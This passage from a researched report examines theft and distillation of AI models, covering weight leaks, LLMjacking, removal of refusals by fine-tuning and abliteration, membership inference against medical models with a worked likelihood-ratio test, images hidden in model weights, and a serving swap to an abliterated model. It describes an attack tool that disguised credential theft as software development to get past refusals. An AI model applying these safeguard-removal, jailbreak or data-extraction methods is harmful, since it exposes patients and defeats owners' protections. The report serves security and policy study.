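The agencies advise American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and to share what they find with each other. They also recommend subtly altering the replies sent to suspected copiers. In medicine this would be dangerous, because a hospital that sends thousands of scans can look like a copier, and a doctor might act on an altered answer.

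### How a distilled copy differs from stolen weights

Stolen weights give exactly the same answers as the original when the thief runs them with the same code and settings. A substitute is most reliable on inputs like those the thief sent. If the thief queried the chest classifier only with adults' X-rays, the substitute might often disagree with it on children's, and the thief might not find out.

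Copying a model by querying it doesn't require breaking into the owner's systems, as stealing its weights does, but the copier has to pay for queries and training, while a weight thief pays almost nothing for training. To match a leading chatbot, the copier also needs a strong model to start from. This can still be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The three agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company allegedly got by distillation.

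Stolen weights retain whatever the model learned in training about refusing dangerous requests, though the thief can try to remove it by fine-tuning. A substitute learns to refuse only if its training examples contain refusals, which the copier can delete. Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but a company that distils a model can add safeguards of its own.

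A substitute probably poses less risk to patients in the training data than stolen weights do. It is trained on the classifier's answers, without access to those patients' X-rays, whereas someone with the stolen weights can examine the weights directly for signs that a particular person's record was used. Patients have less protection when the copied model is a report generator, because it might repeat details from its training data in the reports used to train the substitute.

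### Is distillation theft?

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, sets out the case for treating these campaigns as theft. The companies doing the copying benefit from research without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind it, which gives the companies that do pay less reason to invest in that work. The journal also raises the concern that the abilities could reach China's military, though that would be a concern even if the companies had developed them honestly.

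Critics reply that American developers apply a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. American companies also distil Chinese models. Nvidia, for example, trained its own models on data generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, according to 科工力量's *美国三大安全机构，盯上中国AI蒸馏* (2026), but the licences of both models allow this. The lawsuits are the better comparison, because they are also about learning from someone's work without their consent.

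虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) objects that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three different things: training on a model's outputs against the terms of use, opening accounts under false identities, and secretly forwarding customers' requests. The distinction is useful because a company could train on outputs while using an honest account and paying in full, which looks more like a breach of contract than theft. Using false identities is deceptive whatever the company does with the replies, and secret forwarding mainly wrongs the customers. None of the three involves taking the model's files, and it is a separate question whether trade-secret law protects answers that a company sells to the public.

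## What thieves do with stolen general-purpose models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the owner, both for anything a paying customer could do and for things the owner would have blocked. By contrast, a company that distils a rival's chatbot depends on the rival for every new reply, and the rival can close its accounts. The best-documented criminal trade, however, is in stolen access to models that stay on their owners' machines.

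### Safeguards that stay behind

When someone asks a commercial chatbot to help write ransomware, the model may refuse because it was trained to. If it doesn't, a filter (usually a separate program that checks requests and replies) may block the answer. The provider may also notice many similar requests from the same account and close the account. Of these safeguards, only the refusal is part of the weights. The filter, the monitoring and the account system run on the provider's machines, so they don't protect a copy that a thief runs elsewhere.

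The owner can't recall or repair a stolen copy. If users find a way to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, the owner can fix its own service, but the stolen copy keeps the weakness. The owner also has no record of what the thief asks the copy to do, which makes misuse hard to count and to stop.

### Removing trained refusals

A thief can remove the refusals too, either by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters withstood nine kinds of tampering. It scored the altered models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how fully and convincingly the model complied. It excluded any result in which a model lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, since a compliant model is little use to a criminal if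 tampering has made it much less capable.

Even with that limit, at least one kind of tampering pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

Tampering is also cheap. Researchers measure a model's resistance to it in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands of steps or more, but Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would need far more hardware, but it would still cost a tiny fraction of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

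Newer models are not consistently harder to strip of their refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models. Abliteration is a nickname for editing refusals out of the weights without further training. After the established kind of edit, the newer model's refusal rate on 972 harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a more recent method, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Each edit was limited to a fixed amount of computing, so an attacker who used more might remove more of the remaining refusals.

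Removing refusals makes a model more likely to comply with unsafe requests, but not necessarily better at carrying them out. Young cites an experiment in which such an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The danger of a stolen model therefore depends mostly on what it could do before the theft.

Developers could instead try to slow thieves down by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a thief would have to teach the model the missing material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that missing knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Its experiments gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance as a filtered one, with little effort, by changing how the model's weights were expressed mathematically, so the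 filtering itself may have contributed little.

### Leaks of weights and what followed

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. The company confirmed the break-in, and its new image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran it on home graphics cards without paying and blended its weights into free models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts, which is hard to reconcile with this case unless one excludes specialised models like NovelAI's.

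Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked in March. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run a smaller version on a laptop. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to warn that criminals could use the leaked models for fraud, malware and harassment. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July.

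In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. Other users then made and shared modified versions.

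Intruders reached incomplete weights at Fireworks AI in October 2026. Those weights may belong on this list, but it is unclear whether any left the company.

After the three earlier leaks, people mainly used the models for free and built on them without a licence. The fraud and malware that the senators feared are much harder to link to a leak, partly because nobody monitors a leaked copy and partly because criminals could soon openly download a better model, Llama 2. None of the three leaked models was very dangerous by today's standards, so they are weak evidence of what would follow the theft of a leading model in 2026.

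### Theft of paid access

The security company Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" for the unauthorised use of a large language model through stolen credentials or an unprotected server. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which intruders use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An LLMjacker normally gets only query access, which the owner can cut off.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, presents the results of Google's investigations into such cases. Fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport organisations in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific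 region.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which victims had never switched on the AI services they were billed for. An intruder with enough rights in a company's cloud account can switch these services on. A hospital that used the cloud only to store scans could therefore receive a large bill for a chatbot that none of its staff had used.

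Sugue also describes a service that sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and left one victim with nearly $1 million in costs. It could charge so little because it paid nothing for the models. In another case, intruders made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours.

Google has seen groups in the trade start to specialise. Some break in, while others run gateways that pool stolen accounts and resell access. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

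Some thieves use the models for further attacks. In summer 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators of an attack tool sent it their full instructions. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that the tool was meant to use hijacked models to find targets, break in, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 actions without asking for human approval. In the instructions, the operators also tried to get round commercial models' refusals by presenting credential theft as ordinary software development.

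The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were probes for models, attempts to use stolen keys or searches for exposed settings files, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). So the figure mostly measures how many people and programs are looking for free models, not how many attacks there were like the one Symantec captured.

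Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research group, also caught three separate operators using its decoys to power hacking tools. Symantec's decoy didn't run the attackers' tools, so its report shows what they intended but not that they harmed anyone.

### Why criminals may prefer access to weights

A criminal who wants to use a model without paying for it can steal access, steal weights or download an open-weight model.

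| | Stolen access | Stolen weights | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays to run it | The victim | The thief | The user |
| Can the owner cut it off? | Yes | No | No |
| Owner's filters and monitoring | Usually still there on commercial services | Gone | Gone |
| How current it is | As new as the victim's service | Ages from the day of the theft | Usually some months behind |

The running cost matters most to small groups. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs at least 1 TB of memory, which eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, with 141 GB each, could just about provide. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, the group would pay about $17,000 a month, while a customer of the resale service paid $60. A group with many customers could spread that cost among them, but it would first have to steal a well-guarded file of a terabyte or more, whereas it might find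 a token for a paid account in public code.

Stolen access also hides the criminal behind the victim's account. If the provider detects abuse, it bans the victim's account, and the criminal moves on to another stolen token. The provider can still read the requests and block dangerous answers, so stolen access is better suited to a few days' use of a capable model than to work that must stay secret for a year. A hijacked private server gives the criminal more freedom because it often runs an open-weight model without filters.

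Google compared LLMjacking with cryptojacking but did not address in its forecast whether criminals would rather have weights. Their preference for access is an inference from the costs and from the cases investigators have found. Those cases may overrepresent LLMjacking, because its victims get a bill, whereas victims of weight theft may never notice.

### How much danger a stolen frontier model adds

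Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon can already download a model that won't refuse to help. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A theft adds to the danger only to the extent that the stolen model can do more than these models or makes the same capabilities available sooner.

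Researchers call this difference marginal risk. In a 2023 policy brief, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued that there was little evidence that published weights added much marginal risk. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, went further, telling VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks because the weights of capable models were already free.

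In the same article, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file with Claude's weights. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight theft, thought it plausible that models would matter for national security within two years, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Both worried mainly about future models, and Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks.

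Nevo's two years ended in late 2025. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers have since warned that their models may be crossing thresholds for dangerous abilities. The limited evidence from 2023 therefore can't settle the question for today's models. It is also hard to measure what a stolen model would add, because few developers have published tests of how dangerous open-weight models become after tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

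The best argument that theft doesn't add much risk is that open-weight models catch up quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on a general index of ability on 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By that measure, if a thief had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model for free about two months later.

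George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that open-weight models were "getting almost as good" as the leading ones and were available without guardrails to anyone. He meant this as a warning, but if he is right, criminals also have little to gain from stealing a closed model.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they take about 4.4 months to match closed models on the length of tasks they can complete. For cyberattacks and defence, the research group Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The general index therefore understates what a hacker would gain from a stolen model. None of these figures measures the lag in biology separately.

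They also start from the day a closed model becomes public, and Raschka points out that companies may have had equally good private models earlier. If a thief takes a model three months before its release, and open-weight models match its hacking skills six months after release, the thief has up to nine months' lead over people who rely on free models. For the first three months, most defenders don't have the model either, so the thief can use it to look for flaws in software before they can use it to find and fix them.

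Biology differs because the attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a model cannot supply. But an attacker might need only one good answer, and publishing a better model later doesn't undo an outbreak. If a closed model could give real help with a biological weapon and no open-weight model could, its theft would matter even if open-weight models caught up within a few months.

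Hardware costs and the speed at which models become outdated discourage criminals more than states. A government with its own data centres can run thousands of copies at once and wait months for a slow transfer to finish. How much a state gains depends on what it already has. China's companies are only about three months behind on Raschka's index, so a released model would give China a short lead, though an unreleased one could give it more. A state with plenty of chips but no leading developer would gain the most.

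Even a state with good models of its own could benefit from a stolen one. It could distil the model without paying for queries or opening fake accounts, and read the reasoning that American companies hide from their users. It could also ask about military targets without revealing its questions to the company that built the model. A model with publicly released weights offers the same privacy but is usually less capable.

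## What a stolen medical model reveals about patients

A stolen medical model can expose the patients whose records the hospital used to train it. The chest classifier's file contains about 25 million numbers and no X-rays. But training adjusted those numbers to fit particular patients' X-rays, and some patients' influence on them is easier to detect than others'.

### Why a model gives away its training data

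A trained model is usually slightly more confident about the records in its training data than about similar ones outside it. For an ordinary X-ray the difference is tiny, because thousands of similar X-rays push the weights in the same direction. For an unusual X-ray it can be large, because the model may have to learn something specific to that image to get it right. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical research suggesting that models need to fit such unusual records to reach their best accuracy. If so, careful training alone won't remove the large differences for these records.

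An attacker can exploit these traces in several ways. Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was in the training data, and the attacker must already have at least part of that record. Reconstruction, or model inversion, means recreating records the attacker doesn't have. Extraction applies mainly to language models, which may repeat passages from their training data when given the right opening words.

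Reconstruction of training images currently looks like the smallest danger for a classifier. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, explain that inverting a finished model tends to produce generic features, because the model discards most individual detail as it learns. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, however, describe earlier work that recovered dozens of nearly perfect training images from a network's weights. These methods have worked only on models trained on a few thousand examples at most, and mostly on much simpler networks than ResNet-50.

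### When membership reveals a diagnosis

The harm from membership inference depends on whose records the hospital trained the model on. If it trained the chest classifier on everyone who had a chest X-ray there, a successful attack reveals little to someone who already has the patient's X-ray. If it used only X-rays from patients at its HIV clinic, the same attack reveals that the patient has HIV.

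Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An employer or insurer that had someone's blood test could learn that the person had cancer by finding out that the test was in the model's training data.

Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, tested an attack that tries to tell whether a record was used to train a model that classifies cancer doctors' notes. The attack gives each record a score. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The attack reached 0.71, but against a model that was overfit, meaning it matched its training data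 too closely.

They also trained a second model on public hospital records that the first had labelled, hoping to get a version that other hospitals could safely use. The attack on this model scored 0.55, close to guessing. But that score is weak evidence of safety, because the second model had failed to learn from the overfit first model and gave practically the same answer for every note.

### The likelihood-ratio test

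The strongest membership attacks that need only query access use a likelihood-ratio test. For one patient's X-ray, the classic version works like this:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on similar X-rays, including the patient's X-ray in the training data of about half of them.
2. They run the X-ray through every reference model and record the probability p that each gives to the correct label. They convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
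3. They fit one bell curve to the models trained with the X-ray, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the models trained without it, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
4. They run the X-ray through the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at the value it returns. The ratio of the heights is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the means are 2 and 1, which correspond to confidences of 88% and 73%, and both standard deviations are 0.5. If the stolen classifier returns a value of 2, the "with" curve is 7.4 times as high as the "without" curve. The chance that the patient was in the training data is then 88% if half of all candidates were in it, but only about 7% if one in a hundred was. Researchers therefore often test how many training records an attack can find while raising almost no false alarms.

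An auditor can use the same two curves to calculate how exposed the record is:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, the formula gives Φ(1 / √0.5) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. About 92% of the time, a model trained with this X-ray would be more confident about it than a model trained without it. If including the X-ray made no difference, the means would be equal and the score would be 0.5.

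### The *Nature* audit

Knolle and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, calculated this score for individual records in seven datasets. Two contained chest X-rays, and the others contained skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so every record was in the training data of about 100 models. They gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records, because identifying one record as training data is enough to show that the patient was in the training set.

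In every dataset in the main audit, the attack was highly successful against a few patients, and for some it was almost perfect. Earlier studies usually reported an attack's success across all records together, and by that measure the audited models looked safe, with results close to guessing. A few vulnerable patients barely change the overall figure. If 10 patients out of 10,000 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.5005.

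Poor training doesn't explain the result, because the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting and their models diagnosed nearly as well as published ones. Picking each patient's highest score inflates the numbers a little, but with this many models, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of only about 0.04, far too small to produce scores of 0.95.

The number of highly exposed patients rose steeply with more capable models. The figures for the skin photographs show the share with a score of at least 0.95:

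| Model | Image width in pixels | Highly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, about 1.5 million parameters | 64 | None |
| Larger network of the same type | 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, a newer and larger type | 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same transformer | 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity. But the last and largest jump came from giving the same transformer bigger images, so image detail seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. The chest classifier uses images 224 pixels wide, so its patients could be more exposed than the audit, which used small images, suggests. The skin dataset had no patient identifiers, so the study counted each photograph as a separate patient. Exposure also rose with model size in one of the chest X-ray datasets, though it was generally lower there.

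Training hundreds of models is a lot of work for an attacker, so the researchers also tried a less demanding version of the test on two public chest X-ray models. It needed no graphics chip and only one reference model, which was also free to download. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training records and the other records came from different hospitals, so the attacks may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart.

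An attacker sometimes needs only part of a patient's record. In the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Some heart patients also remained highly exposed when the attacker had only one of the electrocardiogram's twelve leads, similar to what a smartwatch records.

### Which patients are most exposed

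Knolle and colleagues compared groups of patients by looking at the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected from their share of the dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and cancer patients 18% more often.

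The differences were larger for mammograms. Images with findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models were trained only to classify breast density, without any tumour labels.

Most of the heavily exposed groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset. This fits the idea that unusual records leave clearer traces in a model, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so other factors probably matter too. The result is worrying for medicine because patients with rare conditions often have the most to lose if someone discovers their diagnosis.

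### What the weights add

The *Nature* audit assumed that attackers could only query the model. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that access to the weights poses a larger threat, but they excluded it as unrealistic for carefully deployed models. Someone who steals the classifier has the weights, so the audit's results are closer to a minimum for that attacker. The thief can also read exact probabilities from the stolen copy, even if the hospital's system rounds them.

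Researchers disagree about whether looking inside the model helps an attacker more than querying it does. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) argued mathematically that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss, a measure of how far its answer is from the correct one. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still relies on this result and describes attacks that only query the model as nearly as effective as those that use its weights.

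Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reply that the proof's assumptions don't hold for the way developers normally train neural networks. They built an attack that uses the weights to estimate how strongly a record influenced the finished model. It worked much better on shopping records than the best query attack did, but the two were close on simple images. Their attack assumes that the attacker knows all the other training records, and it gets much worse without them. A query attack given the same knowledge reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for theirs, so the weights do seem to have helped.

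The attack by Golbari and colleagues requires less of the attacker, who needs the weights and a pool of candidate records that includes at least some of the training data. It relies on the theory that a trained network's weights are roughly a weighted sum of the effects that individual training records had on them. The attack calculates each candidate's effect, then finds the combination of effects that best reproduces the weights. Candidates that contribute a lot to that combination were probably in the training data.

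The table compares the share of training records that each approach found at a fixed rate of false alarms:

| Test | False alarms | Best query attack | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues, shopping records | 1 in 1,000 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Same study, clothing images | 1 in 1,000 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Same study, handwritten digits | 1 in 1,000 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Golbari and colleagues, photographs, training details unknown | 1 in 10,000 | 2.27% | 5.32% |
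| Same study, training details known | 1 in 10,000 | 7.59% | 3.67% |

Judging by the last two rows, a thief who has only the weights file would probably do better with an attack on the weights, but one who also took the training settings from the registry might do better running the query attack on the stolen copy. Golbari and colleagues also tested ResNet-50, the network used in the chest classifier, and found that using the weights raised the detection rate from 1.02% to 1.80%. Neither study used medical data, so the gain for a hospital's model could be larger or smaller.

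A suitable pool of candidates may also be hard to get. An intruder who had copied the hospital's whole image archive would have one, but would already know much more about the patients than membership inference could add.

### Memorised text and health records

Language models can reveal more than a patient's membership in the training data because they produce text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to diagnose diseases, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left patients' identifiers in the records to measure how many the model would reproduce. In 10,000 responses, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, comprising 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

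Removing identifiers before training would have prevented much, but not all, of this. The researchers read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use, that the standard definition of an identifier doesn't cover.

The model copied much more training text when the researchers put more in the prompt. With 50 tokens, 2.3% of responses contained a run of at least 30 tokens from the training data, and with 500 tokens, 28% did. Before fine-tuning, the same model produced such runs in 7% of responses with 500 tokens, presumably because medical notes share many stock phrases. Stopping the training early would not easily solve this, because in a related model copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through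 the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Further training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model on new tasks, up to 87% of the memorised passages they compared were present both before and after fine-tuning. Those passages came from public medical texts, but patients' notes might persist in the same way.

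Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that counting names can exaggerate how much a model has memorised. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries, prompted them with the text immediately preceding a person's name, and counted every completion that matched any name in the dataset. After fine-tuning, a model with 1 billion parameters produced 1,604 matches, fewer than the 1,940 it had produced before, when it could not yet have memorised the summaries. A model with 3 billion parameters went from 945 matches before fine-tuning to 4,803 after, which is better evidence of memorisation.

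Very few completions put the right name in the right place. The 3-billion-parameter model did so six times, the same number as before fine-tuning. A thief could therefore get real patients' names from such a model without knowing which were real or which notes they belonged to. But the thief could read the probability of every possible completion, which chatbots often hide, and use it to rank the guesses. Ages and dates, which made up 69% of the identifiers in the Yale experiment, are also easier to guess than names.

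Some health models process diagnosis and treatment codes instead of text. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested one that predicts the next codes in a patient's record. Given only demographic details, the model flagged no one as having a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 codes of each record, with directly related codes removed, it flagged 202 patients for mental-health diagnoses. Of those patients, 72% had such a diagnosis, compared with 6% of all patients.

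A model that correctly predicts a patient's condition hasn't necessarily memorised it, since a good medical model should be able to infer one condition from others. One model predicted HIV after a blood test showed very few of a certain type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls. The researchers considered this more suspicious, but drinking causes falls, so the model could have learned a general pattern. To tell the difference, they changed personal details such as age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised that patient. In the examples they describe, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, and their membership attack did little better than guessing.

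Other researchers have reported AUCs from about 0.5 to 0.9 for membership inference on language models. In *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) attribute this range to differences between the models tested. Attacks barely work on large models trained on huge, varied collections of text, but they can work well on small models fine-tuned on narrow data, the kind of model a hospital is likely to have. Such results are also relevant to the legal question of whether a model's weights are personal data.

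### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. At each step of training, the software caps how far one record can move the weights and then adds random noise. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, including a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, so the formal guarantee is weak, though the noise may still stop many real attacks. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights, which makes it especially useful against theft. But the hospital has to apply differential privacy during training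 and can't add it to a stolen copy.

In the *Nature* audit, patients' exposure fell as ε got smaller, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores still exceeded the limit that the guarantee implied. The guarantee covered single records, and many patients had contributed several. The mammogram dataset averaged more than 18 images per patient, and by the usual rule, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each image weakens to about ε = 18 for all of a patient's images together. Knolle and colleagues therefore recommend applying the limit to each patient instead of each record.

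Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite recent studies in which strong protection barely reduced performance, whereas Aroua and colleagues conclude that it often makes clinical models substantially worse. The loss probably depends on the task and is likely to be greatest for rare diseases, because the noise hides details found in only a few records. In tests by Szep and colleagues, differential privacy reduced the number of completions matching any name in the discharge summaries by over 60%, more than any other method they tried. But training was unstable, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

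### Patient data hidden on purpose

Someone can also put patients' data into the weights deliberately. Hospitals sometimes let outside researchers train models inside a secure data store and take away only the finished model. *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022) showed with CT and MRI scans that such a model can carry out compressed images. The network performed its official task, such as outlining organs, and also learned to turn short codes back into scans.

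*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) extended the idea of hiding scans in an exported model to models for any image-processing task, and reconstructed the images with high fidelity outside the store. Someone checking the export for patient files would find only a model. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) continues the work on hiding scans this way.

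Someone who trains a model may not know that it contains hidden data. Kim and colleagues altered a package of shared training code so that it stored some of the training images in the model's weights and protected them from being overwritten. Whoever planted the code would need only a copy of the finished weights to recover the images. In their tests, the attack hid 100 images per model and recovered nearly perfect copies. Compressing the model, which destroys data hidden by simpler methods, reduced the images' quality but left them recognisable. In a user study, 93.3% of participants failed to spot the malicious code.

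These tests used handwritten digits, everyday objects and faces, not medical scans. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 values. If each weight stored one value, 1% of the chest classifier's weights could hold about 60 such images. At the classifier's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, they could hold only five. To store more, an attacker would have to compress the images or use more of the weights.

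Before releasing a model, a hospital can add a little random noise to the weights or fine-tune it again. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* investigates both defences. Neither is certain to work, since the images hidden by Kim and colleagues survived some further training. Differential privacy doesn't help if the altered training code is also supposed to apply it. The hospital therefore has to check the training code, including any outside packages, before running it.

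## How theft and tampering can harm patient care

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a patient injury caused by a stolen or altered AI model. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies to work out how someone could corrupt medical AI. They describe their eight scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents", and rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three.

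Tampered models could have injured patients without anyone recognising the cause. The US patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A tampered model's mistakes would also look much like ordinary ones, which are common. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors.

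Reports about a device that guides sinus surgery show how hard it can be to trace the cause of a malfunction. In the roughly three years before the device's maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events (Reuters, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). At least 10 patients were reportedly injured by November 2025 (Aaj TV, *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports*, 2026). These reports concern malfunctions, not tampering, and don't establish that the AI was at fault. But if someone had altered the software in one hospital's device, its errors would have appeared among the same reports.

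After a theft of the hospital's chest classifier, patient care can suffer because of what the intruder does next, or because the hospital has to switch the model off. The theft alone doesn't change the classifier's results, because the original keeps working.

### The model swap at Prime Intellect

An intruder who can write to a registry or serving system can replace the model there. The clearest real case involves a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, offered by Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI models for customers. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced a deployment of this model at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. Customers whose requests went to that deployment got answers from the wrong model until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, about 53 hours later.

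The replacement was an abliterated copy of the same model, with its refusals edited out. Anyone could download this copy. The intruder left the rest of the setup unchanged, including the template that formats conversations. When Prime Intellect tested the replacement, its scores on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and τ-bench (tasks that involve using software tools) were unaffected. Its refusals had almost disappeared:

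| Test of harmful requests | Prompts | Original refused | Replacement refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

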